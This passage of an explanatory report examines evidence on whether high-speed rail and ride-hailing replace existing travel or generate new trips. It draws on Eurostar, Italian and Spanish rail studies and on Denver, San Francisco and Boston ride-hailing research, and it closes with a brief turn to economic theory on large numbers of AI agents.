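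The size of Taiwan's forecasting error also depends on the year. The trains carried 43,000 passengers a day at the end of their first year, according to The Japan Times' *Taiwan's Japan-made bullet trains end first year in red but on track* (2008), and 166,000 in 2017, according to the Taipei Times (2018). In 2009 ridership was 56 per cent below the lowest forecast, but by 2017 the gap had narrowed to 8 per cent. Some of that growth came from passengers gradually taking up the service, and some was background growth that a forecaster should not attribute to the trains.

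### Too few travellers, or too small a share

A forecaster usually gets the number of rail passengers by multiplying two others:

rail passengers = all travellers × rail's share.

Suppose the forecast is for 10 million travellers, with 60 per cent going by rail, which makes 6 million rail passengers. If there are actually 8 million travellers and 75 per cent go by rail, the forecast of 6 million passengers is still correct, even though the number of travellers and rail's share were both wrong.

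Booz broke down its 1997/98 forecast in more detail and estimated what each part should have been.

| Millions of passengers in 2010 (rounded) | Forecast | Estimate of what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Remaining build-up after opening | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Growth of the travel market | 5.9 | 0 |
| High Speed 1 and other improvements | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Fare changes | −2.8 | −2.7 |
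| Unexplained | – | 2.7 |
| Total | 13.8 | 9.5 |

The forecasters had expected the market to grow by about 80 per cent between 1997 and 2010. Instead, visits between Britain and the four nearest countries on the continent fell from 25.8 million to 23.8 million. British residents' trips abroad grew overall by 1.9 per cent a year over the same period, but people were going to other places, often on low-cost airlines.

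The breakdown is less convincing because it leaves 2.7 million passengers unexplained. Booz attributes most of them to the decline of flying, as security checks lengthened the wait at airports. That is plausible, but Booz arrived at this explanation after seeing the result, and Eurostar would not release detailed data on fares or passengers. The zero for market growth is also based on visits with Eurostar running, which stayed roughly flat and include trips that Eurostar induced. Without the trains, the market might have been smaller.

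The 2004/05 forecast was within 2 per cent of the outcome because its errors cancelled out, so the accurate total was not a good reason to trust the model. The forecast included 1.2 million passengers from market growth that never happened. But it underestimated the effect of the second section of High Speed 1 by about 0.7 million passengers, and it left out the new airport security rules, which Booz thinks brought Eurostar another 0.7 to 0.8 million.

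Forecasts of rail's share of travel were often more accurate than forecasts of total travel. Forecasts of rail's share between central London and central Paris were reasonably accurate, according to Booz, and over 70 per cent of the air traffic moved to Eurostar fairly quickly. In Korea, *Estimating the Impact on Aviation Demand by High Speed Railroad Service* (2004) tested a stated-preference survey, which asks people what they would choose in a hypothetical situation. Eight months before KTX opened, the researchers surveyed air passengers between Seoul and Daegu, whose answers implied that 14 per cent would keep flying. Two months after the opening, air traffic was at 28 per cent of its earlier level. The researchers attributed the difference to early problems on the railway. New motorways and a weak economy were also reducing air travel in Korea, so the trains may have taken fewer passengers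 than the comparison suggests.

### When rivals respond

The Channel ferries cut fares and promoted duty-free shopping when the tunnel opened, although forecasters commonly assumed that competing services would not change. Anguera (2006), in *The Channel Tunnel*, found that forecasts of the tunnel's share of cross-Channel traffic had been accurate, but that the tunnel reached this share only through a price war. The forecasts had also overestimated the size of the market, so revenue was far lower than predicted.

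The two errors multiply. If a tunnel operator expects to carry half of 10 million passengers at £50 each, it expects £250 million in revenue. If only 7 million people travel and the price war cuts the fare to £35, the same half share earns £122.5 million. The lower fares transfer money from the operators to users, and Anguera found that this transfer was the users' largest gain, ahead of the travel time savings that planners had expected.

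Between 1997 and 2010, average air fares between London and Paris fell by about a quarter in real terms while Eurostar's average fare rose by about 30 per cent, yet Eurostar's share of the combined air and rail traffic rose from about 70 to nearly 90 per cent. A model based only on fares would predict that Eurostar lost share, because it would leave out the longer airport waits that Booz again credits for the gain.

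In 2000, Booz tried to allow for competition by assuming that a low-cost airline would start flying to Paris and that Eurostar would respond with lower fares. It estimated that Eurostar would lose about 1 per cent of its passengers. An airline did enter, and later left, but the competition that mattered came from cheap flights to Spain and central Europe, which people took instead of going to Paris. The model could not predict this loss because it let travellers switch from train to plane on the same route but not change destination.

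Low-cost airlines took at least 7 per cent of the railway's second-class passengers and 18 per cent of its first-class passengers on 84 German domestic routes they entered, according to a study cited in *Does European high-speed rail affect the current level of air services?* (Dobruszkes, Dehon and Givoni, 2013). In China, airlines are still adjusting to a high-speed rail network of 50,000 km. They have cut fares, withdrawn from short routes and formed partnerships with the railway, according to Caixin Global's *China's Transport Price War Shows What Happens When Trains Catch Up to Planes* (2026). These responses affect train ridership differently, so forecasters cannot account for them all with a single assumption about competition.

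### Where the passengers came from

Early Eurostar forecasts predicted which services passengers would switch from, and Booz compares two of these forecasts with later surveys. Both were prepared for Eurotunnel, the company responsible for the Channel Tunnel.

| Source of passengers (millions a year) | 1988 forecast | 1994 forecast | Surveys and sales, 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 5.7 | 4.0 | 2.3 to 3.0 |
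| Ferry | 8.3 | 4.7 | 0.8 to 1.5 |
| New trips | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Total | 15.4 | 10.6 | 4.9 |

The worst error in the early forecasts was to assume that all foot passengers on the ferries would switch to the through train. Later surveys found that over a quarter of them were on day trips, probably to buy duty-free goods, and a train to Paris was no use to them. The forecasts of new trips were closer and, if anything, too low. New trips made up 9 per cent of passengers in the 1988 forecast and 18 per cent in the 1994 one, but about 22 per cent in practice.

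Eurostar is unusual because few of its passengers had an older through train to switch from. Givoni and Dobruszkes (2013), in *A Review of Ex-Post Evidence for Mode Substitution and Induced Demand*, reviewed the evidence on high-speed lines around the world. They found that a few years after opening, about 10 to 20 per cent of demand was induced and the rest was substitution. In most cases the majority of passengers came from conventional trains, and smaller numbers came from aircraft, cars and coaches. Givoni and Dobruszkes warn that the evidence is thin and that results depend heavily on the route. The 10 to 20 per cent is a share of passengers on the new trains. If a line carries 10 million people a year and 15 per cent of its trips are new, it has induced 1.5 million trips, which may be a very small addition to all travel between the cities.

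As with roads, a survey taken a few years after a line opens misses the slower responses. A later survey would catch more of them, but people would find it harder to remember how they used to travel.

### Italy, before and after

In *High-Speed Rail Demand*, Cascetta, Coppola and Velardi (2013) tracked how travel changed when Italy completed the core of its high-speed network in December 2009, which cut journey times by 20 to 40 per cent. They counted passengers on a sample of trains in May and October of three successive years and added data from motorways and airports. Their estimates for travel between the network's six main cities are as follows.

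| Trips a year (millions) | 2009 | Share | 2010 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed rail | 6.6 | 37% | 10.9 | 49% |
| Car | 8.0 | 45% | 8.0 | 37% |
| Air | 1.4 | 8% | 1.7 | 8% |
| Older Intercity trains | 1.6 | 9% | 1.4 | 6% |
| All | 17.6 | | 22.0 | |

The car's share fell by eight percentage points, but people made as many car trips as before. High-speed trains gained 4.3 million trips and all the other services together lost none, but this doesn't prove that nearly all the additional rail travel was new. Because 2009 was a recession year, some of those trips would have come back anyway. Some travellers may also have switched from cars and planes to trains while others took their place.

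Traffic on routes without fast trains gives a rough idea of how many passengers switched from planes and cars. In 2010, air travel grew by 0.3 per cent within the area served by the new trains and by 11 per cent on other domestic routes. If air travel in the first group would otherwise have grown just as fast as in the second, it lost about 360 million passenger-kilometres, equal to 16 per cent of the 2,300 million that high-speed trains gained. The same comparison for motorways suggests that cars supplied less than 2 per cent, even assuming two people in each car. On these estimates, air and car together account for under a fifth of the growth in high-speed travel. The rest came from older trains, background growth and new trips, but the counts don't show how much came from each.

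Cascetta and colleagues infer a "strong" induced effect because the number of high-speed passengers was more elastic to travel time (about −1.6 to −2.1) than rail's share of the market was (−0.8 to −1.1). The gap is weak evidence, because it just reflects the 25 per cent growth in travel by all modes, part of which was recovery from the recession. But rail fares rose by 15 to 25 per cent in the same year, which should have held ridership down.

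A survey can separate new trips from old ones. In March 2008, the researchers questioned travellers between Rome and Naples, where a high-speed line had opened in December 2005. The weekday passengers on the new trains divided as follows:

- 53.7 per cent had used the previous express trains just as often;
- 11.5 per cent had switched from other rail services;
- 6.9 per cent had switched from other modes;
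- 12.5 per cent had not made the journey before;
- 15.4 per cent now made it more often.

The last two groups correspond to the extensive and intensive margins. Together they make up 28 per cent of passengers, well above Givoni and Dobruszkes's range, but the share of trips that were new is smaller. For someone who used to travel four times a month and now travels five, only one in five trips is new. If that were typical, the 15.4 per cent who travel more often would add about 3 per cent in new trips, bringing the total to about 16 per cent.

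The survey also found that some passengers had moved house, mainly from Rome to Naples, and now commuted on the train, a response that usually takes years. They made about 6 per cent of weekday generated trips.

Traffic totals for the same route would have missed all of this. Travel between Rome and Naples by car and train fell from about 17,800 trips a day in 2005 to 13,000 in 2009, because the recession removed more trips than the trains added. A before-and-after count would therefore suggest that the line had induced no travel. The survey avoids that problem, but it depends on people's memories and excludes anyone who had stopped travelling.

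### Spanish motorways

Albalate and León-Gómez (2024), in *High-Speed Rail*, looked for evidence that train trips had replaced car trips by counting the cars still on the road. Their traffic data for Spain's main roads began before the country's first high-speed line opened in 1992, and they used Google Maps to find the roads connecting each pair of cities with high-speed stations.

Their method, difference-in-differences, compares traffic growth on roads parallel to a new line with growth on other roads, much like the British comparisons of improved and unimproved roads. Because Spanish lines opened in different years, Albalate and León-Gómez also used a version of the method that avoids using roads already affected by a line as the comparison for roads affected later. Governments chose routes largely for political reasons, to connect provincial capitals with Madrid, and seldom to relieve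 busy motorways. The choice of route should therefore have had little to do with trends in road traffic, which makes the comparison more reliable.

On average, the new lines did not reduce car traffic. But traffic fell by 6 to 8 per cent on a few stretches of road linking large centres of employment, such as Madrid, Barcelona and Málaga, to medium-sized cities less than an hour away by train.

Looking at individual roads was sensible, because national figures could hardly have shown an effect. High-speed rail travel in mainland Spain grew by about 10 billion passenger-kilometres between 2005 and 2019, and even if all of that had come from cars, car travel would have been only 3 per cent lower. But road counts show only the net change, so if one driver switches to the train and another takes the freed road space, the counts show no substitution.

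### A larger share of the route and just as many flights

Before 1992, conventional trains carried 33 per cent of the people who travelled between Madrid and Seville by rail or air. After the high-speed line opened, rail's share reached 83.6 per cent, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Modal Share before and after the Introduction of a High Speed Train*. These shares do not show how much people fly, although figures like them are common in arguments for high-speed rail.

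Suppose a full airport has 100 departures a day, 20 of them to a city 300 km away. A high-speed rail line to that city opens and the airline drops all 20 flights, so rail's share of the route rises to 100 per cent. Airlines that have been waiting for takeoff slots then use the 20 freed slots to fly to cities 1,500 km away. The airport still has 100 departures a day, but those 20 flights now cover 30,000 km a day instead of 6,000 km.

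In *Is air/high-speed rail integration the panacea to curb the impact of aviation*, Dobruszkes (2025) examines this problem at Frankfurt Airport. He argues that at congested airports, airlines will probably use freed slots for longer flights, which raises the airport's emissions. At airports with spare slots, airlines have no such reason to replace the flights they drop.

The number of short flights can grow even as their share of all flights falls, as happened in China. Cirium's *How high speed rail is reshaping Chinese regional air travel* reports that flights of up to 800 km have fallen from 26.4 to 15.9 per cent of the total since 2011. The total more than doubled over the same period, so the number of these short flights rose by at least 20 per cent. High-speed rail may well have slowed their growth, but the shares alone are not enough to establish that.

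The same could happen with AI agents. If a solicitor's clients moved their routine contracts to agents, the solicitor might spend the freed hours on court work. Solicitors' share of contract work could then fall without their having less work overall.

Redeployed aircraft could also distort the Italian calculation above, which used growth on other domestic air routes to estimate what would have happened on the routes with fast trains. If airlines moved aircraft from the routes with fast trains to the others, the railway caused some of that growth. The comparison then overstates how much air travel the trains replaced, much as comparing a widened road with one that lost traffic to it overstates induced traffic.

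Most econometric studies measure individual routes and so have the same limitation. Dobruszkes and colleagues analysed flights scheduled for January 2012 on 161 European routes with direct high-speed trains. Airlines had abandoned 31 of these routes. In their regression, shorter train journeys were associated with fewer flights and fewer airline seats. But if an airline moves an aircraft from Paris–Lyon to Paris–Athens, this kind of study records only the reduction in flights, because Paris–Athens is not in the sample.

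Airlines can also keep flying with fewer passengers. Spain opened its high-speed lines to competing train companies in 2021, and *Fewer seats, resilient frequencies* (2025) compares air services before and after. Airlines cut seats substantially in the long run, but the number of flights held up. Researchers quoted in Ara's *High speed takes travelers from planes* think airlines switched to smaller aircraft because many domestic flights bring passengers to Madrid for intercontinental ones. Air travel was still recovering from Covid in 2021, which complicates the comparison.

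There is good evidence that fast trains reduce air services on the routes they serve, but only weak evidence that they reduce flying as a whole. In mainland Spain, air travel grew by 18 per cent between 2005 and 2019, while high-speed rail travel grew more than sixfold. Air travel might have grown faster without the trains, but only a study of whole airports or countries, with a credible estimate of how much people would have flown otherwise, could show that.

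### What each method could detect

| Method | Substitution | New trips |
|---|---|---|
| Counting passengers on the new trains | Cannot separate it from new trips | Cannot separate them from substitution |
| Asking travellers in advance (Seoul–Daegu) | Overestimated it (predicted an 86% fall in air traffic; the actual fall was 72%) | Did not ask |
| Asking passengers afterwards (Rome–Naples, Eurostar) | Found it, mostly from older trains in Italy and from air on Eurostar | Found them |
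| Counting all modes before and after (Italy) | Found some, by comparison with other routes | Could not separate them from background growth |
| Comparing motorways with and without a line (Spain) | Found it on a few stretches | Could not observe them |
| Comparing air services between routes (Europe) | Found it on the route | Could not observe them |

Only the interviews with passengers identified new trips directly, but they didn't show how many there were, because "I travel more now" may mean one extra journey a year or one a week. A survey that asked for the number of trips before and after the line opened would measure this better, and one that also interviewed the same people before the opening would not have to rely on memory.

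That requires someone to plan the evaluation before the line opens. When the National Audit Office examined High Speed 1 in March 2012, more than four years after the whole line had opened, the transport department was still writing its evaluation plan. The department could not show that it had collected the data, so the auditors warned that it might never be able to measure the railway's impact reliably.

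## Ride-hailing: passenger surveys, odometers and a reconstructed city without it

Nobody planned an evaluation before ride-hailing arrived. Uber and Lyft kept most of their trip records private, so researchers interviewed passengers, read odometers and tracked the cars independently. One team estimated what a city's traffic would have been like without ride-hailing.

Ride-hailing companies had promised less driving. In September 2016 Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer predicted that private car ownership would "all but end" in major American cities by 2025, according to Fortune (2016). His essay, which Gov1's *Lyft Co-Founder* reprints, relied on self-driving cars. He argued that a company fleet would be better maintained, easier to find and better value than cars that owners rented out. The prediction was wrong, since car ownership per person in America was still rising in 2023, as the figures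 given earlier show.

The companies also expected ride-hailing with human drivers to reduce traffic. *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?* (Erhardt, Roy and colleagues, 2019) describes how it might. Strangers going the same way could share a car. Somebody who lives far from a station could get a lift there and take the train instead of driving all the way. A household that can always get a ride might sell its car, then walk or take the bus for trips it used to drive. But ride-hailing can also add traffic, because drivers travel without passengers between trips, some passengers would otherwise have taken the bus, and cars block the kerb lane when they stop.

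### Asking passengers what they would have done

In the surveys that Erhardt and colleagues cite, 43 to 61 per cent of ride-hailing trips would otherwise have been made by public transport, on foot or by bicycle, or not made at all. All of these rides added traffic to the road. *Potential of on-demand services for urban travel* summarises research in which 8 to 22 per cent of rides were induced demand, meaning trips that people would not otherwise have made.

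To turn such answers into miles, a researcher also needs to know how far the cars drive. Henao, Marshall and Janson (2019) collected both kinds of data from a single car for *Impacts of Ridesourcing on VMT, Parking Demand, Transportation Equity, and Travel Behavior*. One of the three researchers drove a Honda Civic for Uber and Lyft in Denver for 14 weeks in autumn 2016. He gave 416 rides, recorded the miles he drove with and without passengers, and collected 311 passenger surveys. The main question was how the passenger would have made the trip without Uber or Lyft.

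The researchers then converted each answer into the distance that would have been driven without ride-hailing, much as Tirachini and Gomez-Lobo did for Santiago. For passengers who would have driven themselves, they counted the length of the ride plus a short search for parking. They assumed that a taxi would have driven 2.5 miles for each mile with a passenger, and that a friend giving a lift would have driven there and back.

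| What passengers would have done | Surveys | Miles driven without ride-hailing | Miles driven with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken public transport | 69 | 27 | 769 |
| Driven alone | 59 | 670 | 936 |
| Not travelled | 38 | 0 | 370 |
| Walked or cycled | 37 | 0 | 196 |
| Taken a taxi | 30 | 640 | 568 |
| Something else, such as a lift or a hired car | 78 | 635 | 779 |
| All | 311 | 1,972 | 3,618 |

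Ride-hailing therefore led to 83.5 per cent more driving than these passengers would otherwise have caused. About four-fifths of the extra miles came from people who would have taken public transport, walked, cycled or stayed at home. Trips that would not otherwise have been made account for less than a quarter of the extra miles, so most of the extra driving came from people who switched from public transport, walking or cycling.

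As in the Santiago model, this is the effect of the rides themselves and not the growth in the whole city's traffic.

The Denver data are also a small test of the companies' hopes. Passengers asked for a shared ride 54 times, but the app found them a match eight times. Only 5.5 per cent of passengers were connecting with another form of transport. More encouragingly, about 13 per cent said they owned fewer cars because of ride-hailing.

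### What the answers leave out

Those 13 per cent make the other answers harder to interpret. Suppose a woman sold her car in 2015 because she could always get an Uber. On a ride in 2016, she truthfully answers that she would otherwise have taken the bus, so the researchers count nearly the whole ride as extra driving. But if Uber had never existed, she would still own the car and would have driven. Her answer covers only what she would have done without Uber that evening, but measuring Uber's effect on a city requires knowing what would have happened if it had never come. Henao and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which makes their estimate of extra driving too high for people like her.

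A survey of firms that use AI agents could go wrong in the same way. A firm might say that without its agent it would send this month's accounts to an outside accountant, even though it would still employ a bookkeeper if agents had never existed.

Other omissions make the estimate too low. The calculation assumes that passengers would have gone to the same place without ride-hailing, but some may have picked a restaurant farther away because the ride was easy. Surveys of passengers also exclude everyone who stayed on the bus. A later study by Erhardt and others found that bus ridership in San Francisco fell by roughly 10 per cent over Uber's first five years there. Lower ridership could lead to service cuts and still more driving, as in the Downs–Thomson paradox.

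After Uber and Lyft left Austin, Texas, over a change in the law on background checks for drivers, researchers could ask people what they had actually done without the services. In a survey that Henao and colleagues describe, 41 per cent of respondents had switched to a personal vehicle, 3 per cent had switched to public transport, and 9 per cent had bought a car. In Denver, where passengers were asked what they would do without ride-hailing, 22 per cent named public transport. People may overestimate how willing they are to take public transport, but the two cities differ, and Austin soon had a non-profit ride-hailing company that some former Uber passengers could use.

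The wording of the question matters too. *How ride-hailing services influenced vehicle use and ownership* (Montilla, Hui and Chatman, 2025) describes a survey that asked frequent ride-hailing users how they would make their most regular trip if their usual way of making it were unavailable. Sixty-six per cent said they would drive and only 14 per cent said they would take public transport. This is weak evidence that ride-hailing mostly replaces driving, because they may not have usually made that trip by ride-hailing.

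### How far the cars drive empty

The Denver car drove 4,951 miles, and 40.8 per cent of them were empty. The driver tried to keep that share low by parking soon after dropping off each passenger, refusing requests from more than 15 miles away, and excluding his journey to work from the figures. Averaged over all its miles, the car carried 0.8 passengers, compared with one person in a private car carrying only its driver.

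San Francisco's transport authority had estimated that ride-hailing cars there were empty for only 20 per cent of their miles. Most of the gap with Denver comes from what counts as empty, and the Denver mileage itself gives very different results depending on the definition. The San Francisco researchers tracked cars only while they were waiting for a request, so they counted the drive to the passenger as part of the ride. They also left out drivers' journeys to and from work.

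| Miles that count as empty | Empty share of the Denver car's driving |
|---|---|
| Between rides, before the driver accepts a request | 15% |
| The same, plus the drive to the passenger | 30% |
| The same, plus the drive home after work | 41% |

The first two rows exclude the drive home from the total as well. So by San Francisco's definition, the Denver car was empty for a smaller share of its driving than the San Francisco cars were. Henao and colleagues also analysed about 1.5 million rides from the non-profit company in Austin and estimated its empty share at 49 per cent, including commuting. Erhardt and colleagues cite an estimate of about 50 per cent for New York.

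The middle row is a better starting point for robotaxis than the last, because a robotaxi has no driver who needs to get home. But robotaxis still have to return to a depot for charging and cleaning, and a car that isn't allowed to wait at the kerb has to keep moving. The 30 per cent comes from a human driver who parked whenever he could, so it doesn't measure how robotaxis behave.

### San Francisco with ride-hailing taken out

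Between 2010 and 2016, San Francisco's population grew from 805,000 to 876,000 and the number of jobs from 545,000 to 703,000. Traffic would have got worse even without Uber and Lyft, so Erhardt and colleagues had to separate the companies' effect from that of this growth.

The researchers collected the positions of ride-hailing cars every five seconds for six weeks in autumn 2016, from the systems that supply the companies' apps. When a car vanished in one place and reappeared in another, they inferred that it had carried a passenger between them, and assigned the trip to the quickest route. They could then estimate how many ride-hailing cars used each street at each time of day, and where the cars stopped. They assumed that there were no ride-hailing cars in 2010.

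The researchers then estimated what traffic would have been in 2016 without ride-hailing. They used SF-CHAMP, the city's travel model, which simulates the daily journeys of about 7.5 million people in the Bay Area. Their version described behaviour in 2010 and contained no ride-hailing, which made it suitable as a counterfactual. They ran it with the actual population, jobs and roads of 2016, so they avoided the wrong growth assumptions that made many road forecasts inaccurate.

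They then compared the model's traffic with speeds recorded by vehicles' GPS devices in both years. Because delay grows faster than traffic, they first converted each travel time into the number of vehicles that would produce it. Take the busy road from earlier, where

time = 10 + 20 × (vehicles ÷ capacity)⁴ minutes,

and suppose its capacity is 1,000 vehicles an hour. If the journey took 20 minutes in 2010, the formula implies 841 vehicles. If it took 25 minutes in 2016, it implies 931, which is 90 more. Suppose the travel model predicts 35 more from new residents and jobs, which leaves 55 unexplained. If 80 ride-hailing cars used the road, each added about 0.69 of a vehicle, and the remaining 0.31 is other traffic that it replaced.

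Erhardt and colleagues used a regression to do this for about 7,000 combinations of street and time of day at once, and they also estimated the effect of stopping at the kerb. They estimated that each ride-hailing vehicle added a net 0.69 vehicles to traffic, the figure used in the example. Zero would have meant that ride-hailing only replaced other cars, and one would have meant that it replaced none.

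Finally, they set ride-hailing to zero in the fitted equation and recalculated the city's traffic.

| Average weekday | 2010 | 2016 without ride-hailing | 2016 with ride-hailing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle miles (millions) | 4.92 | 5.28 | 5.56 |
| Average speed (mph) | 24.0 | 22.9 | 20.9 |
| Hours of delay | 64,900 | 79,400 | 105,400 |
| Rise in delay since 2010 | – | 22% | 62% |

Delay here means the time vehicles lose compared with driving on clear roads. Both percentages are calculated from the fitted equation. Measured travel times give a rise of 69 per cent, but there is no measured figure for a city without ride-hailing, so it makes more sense to compare the two calculated figures.

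On these figures, ride-hailing caused 64 per cent of the additional delay. SFCTA, the transport authority whose staff worked on the study, puts the share at "over half". Ride-hailing added only about 5 per cent to the city's traffic but 33 per cent to its delay, partly because the cars were concentrated on the busiest streets and partly because they blocked lanes when they stopped.

The regression estimate of 0.69 fits the passenger surveys fairly well. Suppose ride-hailing cars drive 100 miles, 20 of them between rides. If 39 to 57 per cent of rides replace a car or taxi, as the surveys imply, the other 80 miles remove roughly 31 to 46 miles of other traffic, so the net addition is 54 to 69 miles. The regression gives 69, with a margin of error of about 14.

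### What else could have slowed San Francisco

The speed and position data do not record what passengers would have done without ride-hailing. The 0.69 shows only that traffic exceeded the model's prediction by a wider margin where there were more ride-hailing cars. Anything else that grew on the same streets at the same hours could produce the same pattern.

Uber's representatives suggested deliveries and tourism as other possible causes of the congestion. Visitor numbers rose by 22 per cent, but Erhardt and colleagues calculate that this added at most 1 per cent to trips within the city, and many visitors do not drive. The researchers had no data to test the effect of deliveries from online shopping.

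The travel model may be a bigger worry. It assumes that people of a given age, income and job travel in 2016 as they did in 2010. The number of jobs grew by 29 per cent over that period, and if the model underestimated the traffic that new downtown jobs bring, the regression could attribute that extra traffic to ride-hailing, which was also concentrated downtown. The estimate that each pick-up or drop-off on a major street disrupts the kerb lane for 145 seconds does look high, since getting in or out takes about a minute. Erhardt and colleagues think the queue behind the car needs the extra time to clear. That is reasonable, but the estimate may also include other disruption on busy streets.

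San Francisco is dense and has good public transport, so a ride there is more likely than a ride in a suburb to replace a bus trip or a walk. The researchers do not assume their results apply to smaller or more spread-out cities.

An earlier study of American metropolitan areas had reached the opposite conclusion, that Uber's arrival reduced congestion. It used one congestion figure a year for each area and recorded only whether Uber had arrived. Erhardt and colleagues object that such data can hide an effect concentrated in the city centre and don't include the number of rides.

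### Odometers in Boston

Massachusetts inspects nearly every car once a year and records its mileage. Montilla and colleagues used these records to follow 1,668,215 vehicles in the Boston region from 2010 to 2014. The odometer readings include the miles that ride-hailing cars drive without passengers, which other researchers have to estimate, as long as the cars are registered in the area.

Uber began in Boston and Cambridge in October 2011 and reached the suburbs in stages between July 2013 and October 2014. The researchers compared each car's daily mileage at the same address before and after Uber arrived, and compared areas that had Uber with areas that did not yet have it. They adjusted for the car's age and fuel economy and the neighbourhood's population.

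Outside Boston and Cambridge, cars travelled 0.6 per cent farther once Uber was available. In the two core cities they travelled 0.4 per cent less. Montilla and colleagues treat that fall as no effect because it was not significant at 99 per cent confidence, a strict threshold they chose because they had so many observations. It would have been significant at the more usual 95 per cent.

The study treats every suburb as gaining Uber in 2014, so its suburban result depends heavily on that year. Anything else that made suburban driving grow faster than city driving in 2014 would look like an effect of Uber.

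Following individual cars also almost entirely misses the effect of cars bought to drive for Uber, because they have no earlier mileage to compare with. A second analysis included these cars by averaging all the cars in each neighbourhood. It found 0.34 more miles per car per day in the suburbs, or about 1.3 per cent, which is twice the first estimate.

Both analyses average driving per car, so neither measures total driving. Montilla and colleagues also found 0.022 fewer cars per person in the suburbs, a fall of around 5 per cent. (The summary of an earlier version, *Using Disaggregate Vehicle Data to Investigate How Ride-Hailing Services Influence Personal Vehicle Use*, gives 0.22, but its tables agree with the lower figure.) If each car was driven 1.3 per cent more on average but there were around 5 per cent fewer cars, people in the suburbs drove less in total.

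That would support Lyft's prediction, but such a large fall so soon after Uber's arrival is hard to believe. The number of cars in the data dropped by 8 to 9 per cent between 2013 and 2014, in both the core cities and the suburbs. This looks more like missing records than people giving up their cars, and it happened in the same year the study uses for Uber's arrival in the suburbs.

### Counting registered cars

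Ward, Michalek and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of Uber and Lyft on vehicle ownership, fuel economy*, studied car ownership across the United States. Uber and Lyft entered 224 urban areas at different times, so the researchers could use difference-in-differences, as in the study of Spanish motorways.

On average, vehicle registrations per person rose by 0.7 per cent after Uber and Lyft arrived (95 per cent confidence interval: 0.1 to 1.3 per cent). Michalek, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had expected a fall, according to *When Uber and Lyft enter cities, vehicle ownership increases* (2021). In Streetsblog California's *Study*, he suggests that people may be buying cars to drive for the companies, and says he has talked to some who did. If so, the cars bought by new drivers outnumbered those that passengers gave up or never bought.

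Estimates for individual places vary widely around the average, from an 11 per cent fall in Redding, California, to a 15.7 per cent rise in Gainesville, Florida. Registrations fell significantly in 38 areas and rose significantly in 58. Increases were larger where people already owned more cars.

When Ward and colleagues grouped the same data by state, the average effect changed from positive to negative. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, which also used states, had found registrations 3.1 per cent lower than expected. The positive and negative averages can both be right. For example, a state might have a large city with a million cars and a small one with 100,000. If registrations fall by 2 per cent in the large city and rise by 4 per cent in the small one, the average change across the two cities is a 1 per cent rise, but the state has 16,000 fewer cars. The places with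 increases did tend to be smaller, which fits this explanation.

It is unclear whether ride-hailing reduces car ownership. A study cited by Montilla and colleagues found that it did in Britain, by 2.2 per cent in London boroughs and 1.1 per cent in rural districts. But San Francisco households owned an average of 1.08 cars in 2010 and 1.10 in 2016. Registrations also don't show how far people drive. Selling a rarely used second car removes few miles from the road, while a new Uber driver's car may add tens of thousands a year.

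### Why the results differ

The Denver and Boston results look incompatible partly because they are percentages of different things. Denver's 83.5 per cent is relative to the driving that passengers would otherwise have caused, while Boston's 0.6 per cent is relative to the distance the average suburban car drives. Montilla and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that surveys and simulations may be less reliable than odometers.

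The passenger surveys and the San Francisco study are easier to compare by the share of ride-hailing miles that are extra. In Denver, driving rose from 100 miles to 183.5, so 83.5 of every 183.5 miles, or about 46%, were extra. Planetizen's *Ride-Hailing Drastically Increases Vehicle Miles Traveled* (2021) reports consultant Bruce Schaller's estimates for other cities, which also rely on what passengers said they would have done without ride-hailing.

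| City and researchers | Increase over what passengers would have caused | Extra miles in every 100 driven |
|---|---|---|
| Denver, Henao and colleagues | 83.5% | 46 |
| Chicago, Schaller | 97% | 49 |
| New York, Schaller | 114% | 53 |
| San Francisco, Schaller | 118% | 54 |
| Boston, Schaller | 157% | 61 |
| San Francisco, Erhardt and colleagues | – | 69 |

The last figure is not far from the others, though it comes from traffic speeds rather than passengers' answers. The model of Santiago described earlier gives a lower figure, about 33.

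These figures also allow a rough estimate of the increase the Boston odometers should have shown. Uber completed 28 million trips in the Boston area in its first four years, or about 7 million a year. If each trip involved 12 miles of driving, as in Denver, and 46 to 61 per cent of that was extra, Uber added about 40 to 50 million miles a year. The 1.3 million cars in the data drove about 13 billion miles a year, so the expected increase is 0.3 to 0.4 per cent, and probably less before 2014, when Uber was still growing. The odometer study therefore does not contradict the surveys. Ride-hailing could have added a lot of driving per passenger but little in total, because it had few passengers.

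Much of the contrast with San Francisco is due to timing. The Boston data end in 2014, when ride-hailing had only just reached many suburbs. By 2016 it made up 15 per cent of vehicle trips within San Francisco.

Erhardt and colleagues studied traffic on the streets of one dense city, while Montilla and colleagues averaged over a region where most cars never come near the centre. Odometer records also assign miles to where a car is registered, not where it is driven. About 70 per cent of San Francisco's ride-hailing drivers live outside the city, so a study of cars registered there would have missed most of the ride-hailing on its streets. If Boston's ride-hailing drivers also lived mostly in the suburbs, the miles they drove in the centre would have been recorded as suburban. This could explain why Montilla and colleagues found an increase only outside the core cities.

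The empty-running figures for Denver (41 per cent) and San Francisco (20 per cent) differ mostly because researchers defined empty running differently. Odometers count all the miles under either definition, so the difference explains less than it seems to.

The suburban increase in Boston is still somewhat larger than Uber's ridership would suggest, and nobody has explained the apparent fall in the core cities. It is also unclear whether ride-hailing raises or lowers car ownership over the long run, the subject of the companies' prediction. More recent odometer records would help with the first of these problems. Passengers took more than 53 million ride-hailing trips from Boston and Cambridge alone in 2019, which by the same rough calculation would have increased the region's driving by 2 to 3 per cent. An increase of that size would be much easier to detect.

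## Economic theory and experiments on large numbers of AI agents

Researchers could measure how far ride-hailing cars drove only after the cars were on the road. Much of what we know about large numbers of AI agents comes from evidence that can be gathered before they are deployed, such as economic arguments and simulated markets, roads and teams in which dozens or hundreds of agents interact.

### Why people would use an agent that chooses worse

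In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that using a market has costs beyond the price of the goods. Buyers have to find sellers, negotiate, write contracts and check that sellers keep to them. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that AI agents could do this work at very low cost.

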